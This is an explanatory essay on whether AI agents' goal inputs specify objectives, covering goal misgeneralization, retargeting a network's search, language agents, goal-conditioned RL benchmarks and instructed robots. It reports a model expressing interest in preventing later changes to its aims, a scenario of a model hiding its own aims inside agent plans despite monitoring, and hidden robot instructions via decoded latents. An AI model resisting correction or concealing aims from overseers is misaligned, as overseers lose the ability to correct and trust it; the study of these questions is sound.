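A specification satisfies the content premise by definition, within its stated range of goals and environments, but it doesn't establish the no-rival or stability premises. The inequality that defines a specification only sets a minimum for the probability of achieving the goal φ, so two agents can satisfy it equally well and differ in everything that φ doesn't cover. If φ is to eventually reach the top-right corner of a grid, one agent may go straight there and another may visit every other cell first.

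The permitted shortfall δ also leaves some room for behaviour that the goal input doesn't reveal. An agent might always reach its goal unless a bell rings, in which case it goes somewhere else. If the bell rings in 5% of attempts and a perfect agent would always succeed, the agent achieves its goal with probability 0.95 and satisfies the inequality with δ = 0.05. An agent that fails 5% of attempts at random does equally well by this standard, and the two could be told apart only by the pattern of their failures.

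### Aims that the input doesn't mention

*Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn, Alex and Krueger, 2023) studied agents in a simple environment where an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often couldn't explain an agent's choice. They proposed that subtle features of the environment determine the choice, and called this implicit goal conditioning.

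If they are right, the environment works as a second goal input that nobody designed. A household robot asked for a cup might fetch it in a kitchen with white tiles but wipe the table in one with blue tiles. Reading the explicit input would reveal only part of what determines the robot's goal. The experiment was small and doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere, but it shows that adding an input for some goals doesn't by itself remove the others.

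Standing objectives can also start out as means to an end. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to open boxes, each of which required a key. When there were more keys than boxes, the agents kept collecting keys they could no longer use. The language model agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* showed a milder version of this, since a key still influenced its behaviour after the experimenters removed the door that the key opened. Sometimes engineers add a standing objective deliberately, as with Meta Motivo's training for human-like movement.

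A standing objective can go unnoticed while the stakes are low. Suppose an agent always receives the same goal input, and acts as if reaching that goal were worth 20 points and each coin 4, with 1 point lost per step. On a grid without coins, it goes straight to the goal. If picking up a coin adds two steps, it makes the detour for a net gain of 2 points and still reaches the goal, so an observer who records only arrivals sees a perfect score. But if it must choose between the goal and a heap of six coins at the same distance, it takes the coins, which are worth 24 points.

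Greater competence can make this worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with learned models of reward and of how the world changes. A better world model usually reduces mistakes, but if the reward model is systematically biased, the improvement lets the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently.

*FAQ*, a forum post about what its writer calls goal agnosticism, describes a system that would satisfy the no-rival premise. Such a system, for example an ideal predictor, would have preferences only about which output it gives for each input. It would therefore have no default incentive to act on the world, and no other goal would compete with one given in its input. It's much less clear that this description fits a system whose developers then train it to complete long tasks.

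### Pointing a network's search at a chosen goal

If an agent has no goal input that works as a specification, an engineer might try to make one from its internal parts. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth assumes that a capable network contains a general search process that can look for ways to achieve any target, and that the network represents the concepts people care about in a form they can identify. If so, an engineer with good enough tools could find the right concept, such as what the user intends, and make it the target of the search.

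If this worked, the engineer would know what the agent was searching for without guessing from its training. Wentworth doesn't consider the plan robust enough for a superintelligence, since someone would still have to choose the target and a slightly wrong choice could be disastrous. He also expects engineers would have to repeat the edit during training, while the search process is still forming.

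Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubts that the systems that matter will contain a search of this kind. A network that can do 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so it has to rely on heuristics, shortcuts that suggest what is worth considering. If it compares only ten plans, most of the work is coming up with those ten, and changing the target may not change that. In the grid, an extreme case is a search that considers four plans, one for walking to each corner, and picks the one that ends nearest the goal. This search is exactly the nearest-corner selector. An engineer can set its target to any cell, but the agent will always walk to a corner and miss the other 96 cells.

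Shah also objects that heuristics are often specific to one goal. In the search method A*, the agent repeatedly examines the cell with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. The estimate is the heuristic. Suppose the agent starts in column 5, row 5, and its heuristic is the distance to the top-right corner. An engineer changes the target to column 3, row 7 but keeps the same heuristic. The search now examines at least 48 other cells before the target. It would examine at least 25 with no heuristic, and at most 8 with a heuristic suited to the new target. With the old heuristic, the agent still finds a shortest route eventually, but it would fail if it had time to examine only 20 cells.

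Wentworth replies that a system can generate its own heuristics. In a maze, the distance to the target ignoring walls is a good heuristic and easy to calculate. On the grid it is |x − x_g| + |y − y_g| for a target in column x_g, row y_g, so the same formula works for any target. He expects trained systems to rely on many heuristics that suit a whole environment rather than one goal. He also points out that people take on very different tasks. One person's job required him to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, get books abroad by Christmas and moderate online debates. Wentworth concedes that most people seldom use this ability and mostly act out of habit.

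Mark Xu raised a harder case in the same discussion, the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish searches through moves, but much of its strength comes from heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win. Those heuristics and its stored table of endgames would no longer help if someone changed its aim to one about the number of pawns. Finding equally good heuristics for the new aim would probably take a separate learning process. Others replied that an AI general enough to be dangerous must have skills that carry over to many tasks, and that a retargeted system could do well enough even if it were less efficient than its rivals.

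Wentworth later explained that he was imagining a search that calls itself on smaller problems. The engineer would set only the outermost target, and the search would choose its own subgoals. Shah agreed that a learned program could work this way and saw no strong reason the plan would fail if it did, but he still expected real systems to depend mostly on skills tuned to their training. Wentworth's maze and Xu's chess program are both fair examples, so how well a network can be redirected to a new goal probably varies by domain. Finding a search process inside a network would not settle the question, because the engineer would also have to know where its candidate plans come from.

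### What the goal refers to

An agent that uses the content of its goal to choose actions still has to work out what that content refers to, and an observer may interpret the goal differently. This is called the pointer resolution problem because a goal is like a pointer that the agent has to follow to something in the world.

Suppose a builder adds a column to the left of the 10-by-10 grid. "Column 3, row 7" could now mean the third column from the left, or the same physical cell as before, now in the fourth column. Both interpretations fit the agent's training. An agent that follows either one is using the goal's content, but an observer who assumes the other will expect it to stop one cell away from where it does. Colas and colleagues note that a goal gets its meaning both from the function that scores attempts and from the policy. If the policy no longer learns after training, only the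 policy's interpretation affects behaviour.

The same problem would affect a retargeted search. A network learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires, so a target that looked clear may turn out to have several meanings. In a discussion of Nate Soares's views, commenters imagined an AI that sets out to make water and then learns that water has an ordinary form and a heavy form. It might alternate between the two and keep undoing its own work, decide that it had wanted heavy water all along, or give 90% of its resources to one and 10% to the other. The goal would still be "water" in each case, so an observer couldn't tell from reading it which would happen.

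### Goals written in plain language

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), argue that people can already read the goals of language agents, which are programs that repeatedly call a large language model and store the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. The program passes the relevant sentences to the model, asks for a plan and acts on it. In one such system, simulated townspeople each received a written backstory that included their goals, and a resident who wanted to run in a local election spent the day winning over his neighbours. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim that the architecture makes each sentence function as the goal, belief or plan it is stored as, so people can find out an agent's goal by reading what it has stored.

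In "Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe", Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect language agents to avoid the mistake made by the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained, which collected more keys than they needed. A language model knows what keys are for, so an agent with the goal of opening chests should collect only enough keys to open them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also estimate how much language agents would reduce the risk of catastrophe. They start from an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that implies roughly a 10% chance of catastrophe from losing control of human-level AI, assuming that someone builds it. Their illustrative calculations lower this to 0.05%, or to 1.9% with more modest assumptions. Both figures depend on assumptions about how much language agents reduce each risk, so they show the size of the claimed reduction but aren't evidence for it.

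The program guarantees that the stored goal reaches the language model, but whether the model pursues that goal depends on its weights. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a future model that has its own aims and writes a plan for a Valentine's Day party that secretly serves those aims instead. They think this would be difficult because the model wouldn't know that its answers controlled an agent, and its weights wouldn't change while the agent ran. To pursue a long plan, it would have to write the plan into the agent's memory, where people could read it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest using a less advanced model to check each plan.

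Critics answered that a capable model could guess its situation from the prompt. For example, a long list of failed attempts at a task suggests that a program is calling the model in a loop. The model also might not need to store a secret plan if it could work out the same plan each time. The original reply has weakened since 2023, because developers now train language models to act as agents, and this training can teach a model what effects its answers have.

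Another critic imagined an agent whose program stores each task as a sentence stating its opposite, then reverses it before use. The defence was correct that anyone who knows the program can translate the sentence back, and the same would work for the grid agent that walks to the mirror image of its goal. The program's sentence is easy to translate because a person wrote the reversing step, but nobody has a comparable translation for what the language model's weights do with the sentence.

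### An objective built into the planner

Yann LeCun proposes an agent that uses a world model to predict the results of possible actions and chooses the actions that minimise a cost function. The function combines the current task with fixed terms that limit what the agent may do. Engineers choose these fixed terms and put them where people can inspect them. LeCun argues that such an AI would be controllable and steerable.

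The content premise is better supported here than in most designs, because the planner calculates directly with the objective. But the fixed terms, which work somewhat like innate human drives such as the drive to avoid pain, are hard to write. The researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the design might lead to safe AI, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem with these terms. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to the design that might address his objections.

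A visible cost function can also mislead. An engineer may label a term "human happiness" when it measures how often people smile, and a planner that searches well will find ways to produce smiles, whether or not people are happy. The distance that V-JEPA 2 minimises has the same weakness on a smaller scale.

### Agents that reason about their goals

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, questions whether goals stay stable in language models that reason at length. Developers train these systems to divide a task into subgoals and keep asking what each one is for. An agent sorting product reviews may ask why it is doing so and trace the answer back to the user's request for an evaluation, where it normally stops. Herd points out that only some tag or status distinguishes the request from the subgoals below it, so the agent could continue the same reasoning and ask why it follows requests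 at all.

He accepts an objection to this. An agent gains nothing by exchanging its goal for another, since an agent that wants to fetch the coffee won't fetch it if it decides to do something else. But an agent benefits from understanding its goal better, and a network's weights represent goals imprecisely, so it has a reason to reinterpret its goal. It may conclude that it was never following people's instructions, only continuing whatever suggestions appeared in its prompt.

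Training discourages a model from switching goals halfway through a task, because a model that switches usually fails. This pressure weakens once the model stops switching, so Herd expects training to produce just enough resistance to switching for the situations it covers. The same training also encourages some thinking about goals, because models do better when they interpret requests carefully. Herd concludes that training on many tasks gives a model something like a goal slot, but doesn't ensure that people decide what goes into it or how the model interprets it.

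There is little evidence on this question. As of September 2025, Herd had found no experiments that directly tested what happens when models reason about their goals. He tried this in one long conversation with Claude Opus 4.1, using leading questions. Claude produced many of the arguments that worried him, but needed a lot of prompting to pursue them. It also expressed an interest in preventing later changes to its aims. Such a conversation shows only that the model can follow the reasoning. Herd had earlier hoped that repeated written prompts would keep an agent's goal fixed, and he still thinks some approach of this kind might work.

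### The case for selectors

An agent that doesn't use a goal's content can't reinterpret it. The corner selector also has only four routines, so people can test them one by one. On the open grid, testing every routine from every starting cell would take 400 runs, while testing every goal from every starting cell would take 10,000.

With blocked cells, a tester has to sample. If each of the four routines passes about 440 randomly chosen tests, 1,760 in all, the tester can be 95% confident that every routine fails in fewer than 1% of the environments in the stated range. This result covers every possible goal input, including untried ones, because each leads to one of the four routines. When the input instead specifies an objective, testing randomly chosen goals only gives an average over goals, and a hostile user can look for the worst one. If the input accepts any sentence, the number of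 possible goals is unlimited.

Whether a goal input selects a trained behaviour or sets an objective also affects the risk of misuse. According to Kirk-Giannini, Yum argues that aligning AI systems probably makes the world less safe overall, because malicious people could misuse them. Kirk-Giannini shares many of his concerns, but replies that the case for language agents was about the risk of people losing control of AI. If the goal input only selects among trained tasks, a malicious user who finds none of those tasks useful gets little from the agent.

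Some people who worry about advanced AI also doubt that anyone needs open-ended optimisers. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that developers don't have to build AI systems whose long-term aims would be safe under extremely strong optimisation, because they don't have to build systems with such aims at all. Wentworth says of his own proposal that if general search is necessary for dangerous intelligence, a system without it may not be very dangerous.

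The guarantee for selectors holds only if the tester is right that the agent is a selector. A network may follow four distinct routines on ordinary inputs but mix them, or do something else entirely, on a strange one. The tests also cover only the environments in the stated range, so no number of tests on the CoinRun agent's training levels would have exposed its mistake. An agent with few routines may still have a complex one, since a single routine could plan skilfully towards an aim nobody intended.

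The most practical goal input is probably a fixed menu. A factory arm that sorts parts into four bins could offer four buttons instead of a box for typing instructions, so an operator couldn't request a fifth bin and have the arm use one of the four it was trained on without warning. The operator would predict the arm's behaviour from each button's test record. This can't work for an assistant that has to handle requests its developers never thought of, because new requests have no test record.

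## What agents trained on many goals in simulation do

An assistant without a fixed set of trained behaviours to choose from has to use the content of its goal input, and whether it learns to do so depends a lot on the goals it trained on. In simulation, researchers can choose those goals and then test the agent on others.

### Turning every reached state into a goal

The corner-trained grid agent practised 4 of the 100 possible goals. Hindsight relabelling adds more goals with almost no extra computation by also using the states an agent happens to reach as goals. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the technique. If a grid agent takes 20 steps without visiting any cell twice, the attempt contains 21 positions, which form 210 pairs of a position and a later position. Each pair can serve as a start and a goal.

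Having many goals makes it harder for a selector to succeed in training. If the only goals are the four corners, four routines earn full reward and training stops changing the weights. Those routines fail on 96 of the goals when all 100 cells are used, and each failure changes the weights. The network could still memorise a routine for each cell, but that takes more weights as the number of goals grows, whereas a rule such as "move right while the goal's column is higher than yours" works for every column.

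The simplest test in the 2017 paper used a row of n switches. Each action flips one switch, the goal is a target pattern, and the reward is −1 at every step until the patterns match. DQN, a standard learning method, solved the task for up to 13 switches, and for up to 50 with relabelling. Fifty switches have 2⁵⁰ patterns, or about 10¹⁵, so the agent has almost certainly never seen a randomly chosen target. It probably succeeds by flipping whichever switches differ from the target, which uses the goal's content directly. However, the task suits this rule unusually well, since no switch affects any other.

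Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. For these tasks they used a different learning method, DDPG, which solved none of the three without relabelling and all of them almost perfectly with it. The policy's input gave the target's position relative to the object, which probably helped, because moving a box 10 cm to the left then looks much the same anywhere on the table. Training on many goals was also faster than training on one, even when only one goal mattered.

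Of several ways tested to choose the replacement goals, using states from later in the same attempt worked best, and it was the only one that solved the sliding task almost perfectly. Using states picked at random from the whole of training worked worst. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that policies trained on distant goals respond less to their goal input.

Relabelling can add only goals that the agent reaches, so if the agent never enters the left half of the grid, no cell there becomes a goal. Relabelling also pairs each goal only with starting points from the same attempt, so an agent may have practised every start and every goal but only a small share of the start-goal pairs.

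### Joining pieces of separate recordings

Suppose some recordings show a robot going from the kitchen to the hall and others show it going from the hall to the garden, but none show it going from the kitchen to the garden. Making that trip requires *stitching*, which means joining pieces of separate recordings into a new route. This is a test of recombination because the robot must combine a start and a goal that never appear together in one recording.

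Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, explain why the popular supervised goal-conditioned methods should fail this test. These methods take a state s from a recording, treat a later state in the same recording as the goal g, and train the policy to copy the action taken in s. No recording contains both the kitchen and the garden, so there is no action to copy for that pair. Even infinitely many recordings of the same kind would leave the pair out. The policy's behaviour in the kitchen when its goal is the garden therefore depends on how the network happens to generalise.

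Temporal-difference methods, which learn the value of a state from the value of the next one, can fill this gap. Suppose each trip takes five steps and each step gives a reward of −1. The second set of recordings shows that the hall has a value of −5 when the goal is the garden. The first set shows how to get from the kitchen to the hall, so the kitchen has a value of −10 and the best first move is towards the hall. This works only if the two sets of recordings meet in the hall, or at least pass through states that the network treats as similar.

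Ghugare and colleagues checked the standard maze recordings used to test stitching, and found that most of the start and goal pairs in the tests already appeared together in the training data. Earlier successes on these mazes therefore showed little about stitching. The team made new recordings in which each demonstrator stayed within its own region of the maze, and tested the agents on trips between regions. Two well-known supervised methods, RvS and Decision Transformer, struggled. Neither ten times as much data nor more layers helped Decision Transformer much.

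Changing the training data did help. Ghugare and colleagues looked for another recording that passed close to the original goal and replaced the goal with a state from later in that recording. In the example, this adds "from the kitchen, go towards the hall" as an example for the goal "garden". Across ten environments, the change improved generalisation by up to 2.5 times. However, the method needs a way to measure which states are close, and straight-line distance can be wrong, for instance when a wall separates two nearby points. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) instead has a supervised method maximise an estimate of the probability of reaching the goal.

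### How far the agents get

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a large set of tests for agents that learn to reach goals from recordings alone. In the maze tests, one set of recordings contains long trips to random places. Another contains only trips of up to four maze cells, so an agent may have to join as many as eight of them to reach a test goal. The table gives the percentage success rates of a simulated four-legged ant in three mazes. The first figure in each pair is for training on long trips and the second for training on short ones.

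| Method | Medium maze | Large maze | Giant maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation with relabelled goals | 29, 45 | 24, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Contrastive RL | 95, 53 | 83, 11 | 16, 0 |
| Quasimetric RL | 88, 59 | 75, 18 | 14, 0 |
| HIQL | 96, 94 | 91, 67 | 65, 2 |

Contrastive RL estimates how well the recorded behaviour reaches each goal, then improves on that behaviour once. HIQL estimates how well the best behaviour would do, and uses one part of its policy to pick a nearby subgoal and another to move towards it. Quasimetric RL learns a distance from every state to every goal under the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct distance. The distance from kitchen to garden is then at most the distance from kitchen to hall plus the distance from hall to garden, which builds some stitching into the method. When the agent was a simple moving point instead of an ant, quasimetric RL scored 84%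 in the large maze after training on short trips and 86% after training on long ones.

Imitation collapses in the large maze when the training trips are short, as one would expect from Ghugare and colleagues' argument. In the medium maze, however, it did better with short trips than with long ones, perhaps because training on nearby goals makes a policy rely more on its goal input. The harm from short trips outweighs this benefit once the test goals are far enough away.

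OGBench also has tests in which a robot arm rearranges cubes. The recordings show the arm moving randomly chosen cubes to random places, while the test goals may require it to swap or stack them. When the agents received exact positions as input instead of images, the best method succeeded in 68% of attempts with one cube, 40% with two, 4% with three and none with four. In another test, the arm must produce a pattern of colours by pressing buttons, each of which changes its own colour and those of its neighbours. The best method succeeded in 95% of attempts with nine buttons but only about 12% with 24, which have nearly 17 million possible patterns.

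Low scores like these don't show that the goal input selects among trained behaviours. Park and colleagues deliberately made some of the tests hard, aiming for at least one version of each type of task in which the best existing method would succeed only 20–30% of the time. They also report success rates, which don't show whether an arm that failed was attempting the requested arrangement or completing a different one.

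An average success rate can also hide large differences between goals. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) gives a separate score for each of five test goals in the large point maze. One method, IVL, succeeded in 94%, 0%, 100%, 3% and 44% of attempts. These scores are a much better guide to when to trust the agent than its 48% average, because it always reached the third goal and never reached the second. The inequality that defines a specification has to hold for every goal in the stated range, so this agent fails it for any range that includes the second goal.

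*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) studied how agents fail on a grid where they pick up boxes and put them down at target positions. In one set-up, the agent practised moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid and was then tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. DQN was almost perfect with one box, but its success fell as boxes were added and reached 0% with four. An agent that carries one box ahead while the others are still behind creates an arrangement it never saw in training. It may then fail because the arrangement is unfamiliar, even if it is able to use the goal.

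The second set-up removed that problem. The agent practised with one of three boxes already in place, then was tested on moving all three. Every arrangement along the way was familiar, and only the pairing of start and goal was new. DQN now did almost as well on the test as in training. Methods that learn from complete attempts, without passing values from state to state, also did well, except for one, which the researchers attributed to poor exploration. To test whether an agent uses its goal, testers should therefore start by changing the goal while keeping the situations familiar.

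Larger networks also narrowed the gap between training and test more than the choice of learning method did. Ghugare and colleagues gained nothing from extra layers, but their agents copied fixed recordings, while those of Bortkiewicz and colleagues learned to estimate values and gathered 500 million steps of their own experience. Size may help only when the training method gives the network something to generalise from. The box experiments used small grids and simple moves, and adding the quasimetric rule made the results worse there, so it's unclear how far these findings apply to robots.

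*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers and Ji, 2025) describes a condition under which practice on nearby goals is enough to reach distant ones. A policy is invariant to planning if it takes the same action towards a distant goal as it would towards a waypoint on the way there. Suppose a grid agent can reach any cell up to five steps away, and its new goal is ten steps away. An invariant policy starts out as if it were heading for the cell halfway along, which it can reach, and from there the goal is within its practised range. The same argument extends its range from ten steps to twenty, and so on. Myers and Ji prove that such policies can exist under some assumptions. The agents tested in OGBench's giant maze with short trips evidently lacked this property, since no method scored above 2%.

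### A requested score as the goal

Some agents take as their goal the total reward they should finish with. The best known is Decision Transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It uses the kind of network found in language models, trained on recorded attempts at a task. At each step the input contains the reward still to be collected and the recent states and actions, and the network learns to predict the recorded action. A user who wants a score of 100 enters 100 at the start. If the agent then earns 10, that number drops to 90.

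In the tests by Chen, Lu and colleagues, agents scored higher when higher scores were requested. In the video game Pong and in simulated running tasks such as HalfCheetah, the requested and achieved scores matched almost exactly over a wide range. Requesting a score on a continuous scale therefore controlled behaviour much more finely than choosing among a few routines would. Requests above the best score in the recordings were less reliable. They led to scores higher than any in the data in some games, such as Seaquest, but not everywhere.

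Ghugare and colleagues asked agents for a score that no recording contained. The recordings came from a simulated room with two keys, each worth 1 point, where two demonstrators each collected only one key. The researchers asked the agents for 2 points, which requires joining the two demonstrators' routes. Reaching a new score can therefore require stitching, just as reaching a new place can. The researchers' change to the training data improved RvS on this task too.

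Luck makes a requested score harder to interpret. Suppose lever A always gives 5, lever B gives 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, and the recordings contain equal numbers of pulls of each. Every recording that ended with 10 shows a pull of B, so an agent asked for 10 pulls B and scores 1 on average, instead of the 5 it would get from A. This is a bad result if the operator wanted as high a score as possible, but the correct choice if the operator wanted exactly 10, because only B can give that score.

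The agent doesn't reliably choose well even when the request is taken literally, because it copies the recordings. Suppose lever A is replaced by lever C, which scores 10 three times in ten, and the demonstrators pulled B nine times as often as C. In 100 recordings, the 90 pulls of B score 10 about nine times, and the ten pulls of C score 10 about three times. An agent that imitates these twelve successes pulls B three times out of four. It scores 10 with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.15, half the probability it would have if it always pulled C. As a specification of "finish with 10", this goal input has a δ of 0.5.

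Later research confirmed that the problem is general. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022 that methods which imitate recordings with a given score need stronger assumptions than temporal-difference methods to find the best policy, including that the environment involves almost no chance. Paster, McIlraith and Ba showed the same year that Decision Transformer and RvS fail in games of chance because they treat lucky outcomes as the results of good actions. A requested score is therefore a rough guide to how well the agent will do in settings that involve little luck and that its recordings cover.

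### Agents in unfamiliar games

The largest experiments train agents on a huge variety of games instead of one maze. In 2021 DeepMind trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D playground in which a program generates the terrain, the objects and the rules. The goal input describes relations the agent should bring about, such as being near a purple cube or having a yellow ball on a particular floor, joined by "and" and "or". Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps and played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, which made up 3.4 million different tasks.

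DeepMind kept some games out of training, including hide and seek and capture the flag. The agents earned some reward in all of the generated test tasks except for a few that people also found impossible, but an agent can earn some reward while playing badly. When the agents had no ready solution, they often moved objects around until the stated relation held, then stopped disturbing them. A routine that ignored the goal would have no way to detect when to stop, so the goal's content affected at least that decision. The equivalent on the 10-by-10 grid is an agent that wanders until it stands on the goal cell. Given enough time, it reaches any of the 100 cells, but it is a poor planner.

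The held-out games were new combinations of familiar relations. An XLand agent can't receive a goal outside its vocabulary, just as agents with successor features are limited to goals their features can express. The results support the view that the goal input sets an objective across a wide range of recombined goals, though the agents fell far short on many of them. On some harder games, the agents needed about half an hour of further training, but then did well at tasks that agents trained from scratch couldn't learn.

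DeepMind's SIMA agents take instructions in ordinary language and play commercial video games. They see only the picture on the screen and act through a virtual keyboard and mouse. In 2024 tests of the first version, an agent trained on all the games but one did nearly as well in the remaining game as an agent trained specifically on it. An agent without language behaved sensibly but without direction. It often gathered resources, a common activity in its training, when it should have walked to a particular place. An agent with an inert goal input would behave this way, so the comparison shows that the instructions affected what the full agent did.

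SIMA 2, which DeepMind announced in November 2025, is built on the language model Gemini. DeepMind says it can follow instructions in games it never trained on, and in worlds that another model, Genie 3, generates from a picture or a description. The first SIMA completed 31% of complex tasks, compared with 71% for people, and SIMA 2 roughly doubled the first version's success rate. DeepMind says SIMA 2 is still weak at long tasks with many steps and at precise control of the keyboard and mouse, and that its memory is short.

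One of SIMA 2's "unfamiliar" test environments was based on Minecraft, and a language model's training text includes a great deal about Minecraft even if nobody trained the model to play it. Success there is good evidence that knowledge from text can affect behaviour through the goal input, but weaker evidence about goals that are entirely new.

### Redirecting an agent that has no goal input

Thomas Bush's *Searching for Goals* studies an agent that receives no goal. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters, and earn a reward for each achievement. It has about 5 million weights and trained for a billion steps. Bush wanted to know whether the agent keeps track of a current aim internally, and whether an engineer could change that aim, as in the proposal to retarget a network's search.

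He first trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes predicted the agent's likely aims accurately, but probes given only the raw observation did just as well, because in Craftax the surroundings and inventory often show what a sensible player would do next. Pushing the network's activity in the directions the probes had found didn't change what the agent pursued. Bush concludes that the agent doesn't seem to represent explicit goals. However, these probes can detect only simple, linear codes, and the raw observation already predicted the aims so well that probes of the network's activity had little room to do better.

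His second method changed the agent's weights. He trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one only for killing cows, and penalised large changes to the weights. He then transferred only the most-changed weights from each copy into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original to match the copy at the new task. He used this method to get the agent to kill cows, make torches or build bridges across water.

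Bush reads this as evidence of "goal-conditioned reflexes" that an engineer can strengthen or weaken. He doubts that the transplanted weights contain a long-range plan, and thinks they probably make the agent respond more strongly when, for example, it sees coal. Each set of weights served one aim, and the original training had rewarded most of those aims. Transplanting weights therefore worked much like a behaviour selector, except that the switch was inside the network and adding a setting took 50 million steps of training. Bush considers the evidence on whether the weights evaluate goals inconclusive, and suggests that agents built on language models may be easier to redirect because their training text covers almost any goal one could want.

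Agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban are nearly the reverse case. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024 and 2025) and Bush and colleagues (2025) found that an agent with no built-in planner had learned to plan. *Searching for Goals* describes the network as searching in both directions, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. The search looks far ahead and is flexible about means, but it serves one goal, and Bush notes that the game makes it infeasible to redirect it to another.

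The Sokoban agent's goal is partly fixed and partly set by its input. The rule that boxes belong on marked squares is the same in every level, but the squares are in different places, and the agent reads their positions from its observation. That part of the input works rather like a specification of where the boxes should go. Moving a mark would change the agent's plan, but marks could not give it a different kind of goal, such as keeping two boxes apart wherever they end up.

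## What instructed robots do with unfamiliar goals

A sentence can express almost any goal, including keeping two boxes apart, so written instructions could give a robot a goal input with a much wider range than marks in a Sokoban level. Most robots that take written instructions now run on vision-language-action models (VLAs). Engineers build a VLA from a vision-language model, a network that has learned from a huge collection of images and text and can already recognise a wine bottle or a stove. They add a part that produces movements, often a separate network called the action expert, and train the system to imitate recordings of robots doing tasks, each paired with an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate". Before using the model on a particular robot, engineers usually fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller set of recordings from that robot and its surroundings.

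Developers hope the model will combine its knowledge of language with what it learns about movement, but training on the recordings does little to encourage this. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a recording contains many images, each with its own movement, but only one instruction. If a scene always appears with the same task, the images are enough to predict the movements, and the policy can ignore the instruction. *How to Instruct Your Robot* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes that in most instructed robots language serves mainly as a "task identifier", which is roughly the input a behaviour selector needs.

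Many experiments on this question use LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks grouped into suites of ten. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction specifies whether the robot should turn on the stove or move the bowl. In LIBERO-Object, the robot puts a named grocery item in a basket, and the arrangement of items differs from task to task. In LIBERO-Spatial, it has to find the right bowl, such as the one next to the plate, and put it on the plate.

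### Joining halves of trained tasks

Quanyi Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, tested whether π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, could recombine movements it had learned. After fine-tuning, π0 succeeded in 98% of attempts on LIBERO-Object, 95% on LIBERO-Goal and 97% on LIBERO-Spatial. Li then wrote 20 new tasks. In each, the robot had learned to reach both the place to grasp an object and the place to release it, but no training recording went from one to the other. For example, π0 had learned to put the cream cheese in the bowl and the bowl on top of the cabinet, and a new task was to put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet. π0 succeeded in 9% of attempts at the new tasks, and three other VLAs succeeded in 1%, 15% and 21%.

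To find out whether π0 lacked the movements or only failed to use them, Li examined how the network represents instructions. It stores each piece of an instruction as a long list of numbers, which every layer updates and the action expert uses to choose a movement. Li ran π0 on 20 recordings of a training task, stored the instruction's numbers at every layer and time step, and averaged them. This produced one fixed block of numbers for the whole task, which Li calls the task's text latent.

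Li then replaced the instruction with blank spaces, so π0 had no information about the task except what it could see. It succeeded in 28% of attempts on LIBERO-Object, 16% on LIBERO-Goal and 23% on LIBERO-Spatial. When Li added the text latent to the blank instruction's numbers at every layer, its success rates returned to 94%, 82% and 81%.

Li also turned the latent back into text by looking up the closest entries in the model's vocabulary, which gave strings of odd symbols mixed with a few recognisable words. Some of the strings for LIBERO-Object contained no word for the item to pick up, yet such strings still worked as instructions in 73% of attempts. Li warns that someone could use them to give a robot hidden instructions.

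Restoring a trained behaviour in this way doesn't show that π0's goal input is a selector. A robot that steers towards whatever its instruction describes also has to encode the description as numbers, and it would act on them if someone pasted them in. The robot's behaviour with new combinations is better evidence.

To get π0 to do the new tasks, Li blended the latents of two trained tasks. Let T₁ be the latent for putting the cream cheese in the bowl and T₂ the latent for putting the bowl on the cabinet. A number α rises from 0 to 1 during the attempt. At each step, Li adds a mixture of the two latents that moves from T₁ to T₂, and subtracts the opposite mixture:

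(1 − α)T₁ + αT₂ − [(1 − α)T₂ + αT₁] = (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂).

At the start, this pushes π0 towards the cream cheese task and away from the bowl task. The push falls to zero at the halfway point and then reverses. The written instruction for the new task doesn't change. With this blending, success on the 20 tasks rose from 9% to 83%.

A cruder method, which left π0's internal numbers unchanged, also worked fairly well. Li gave π0 the instruction for the first trained task, then switched partway through to the instruction for the second, and π0 succeeded in 69% of attempts.

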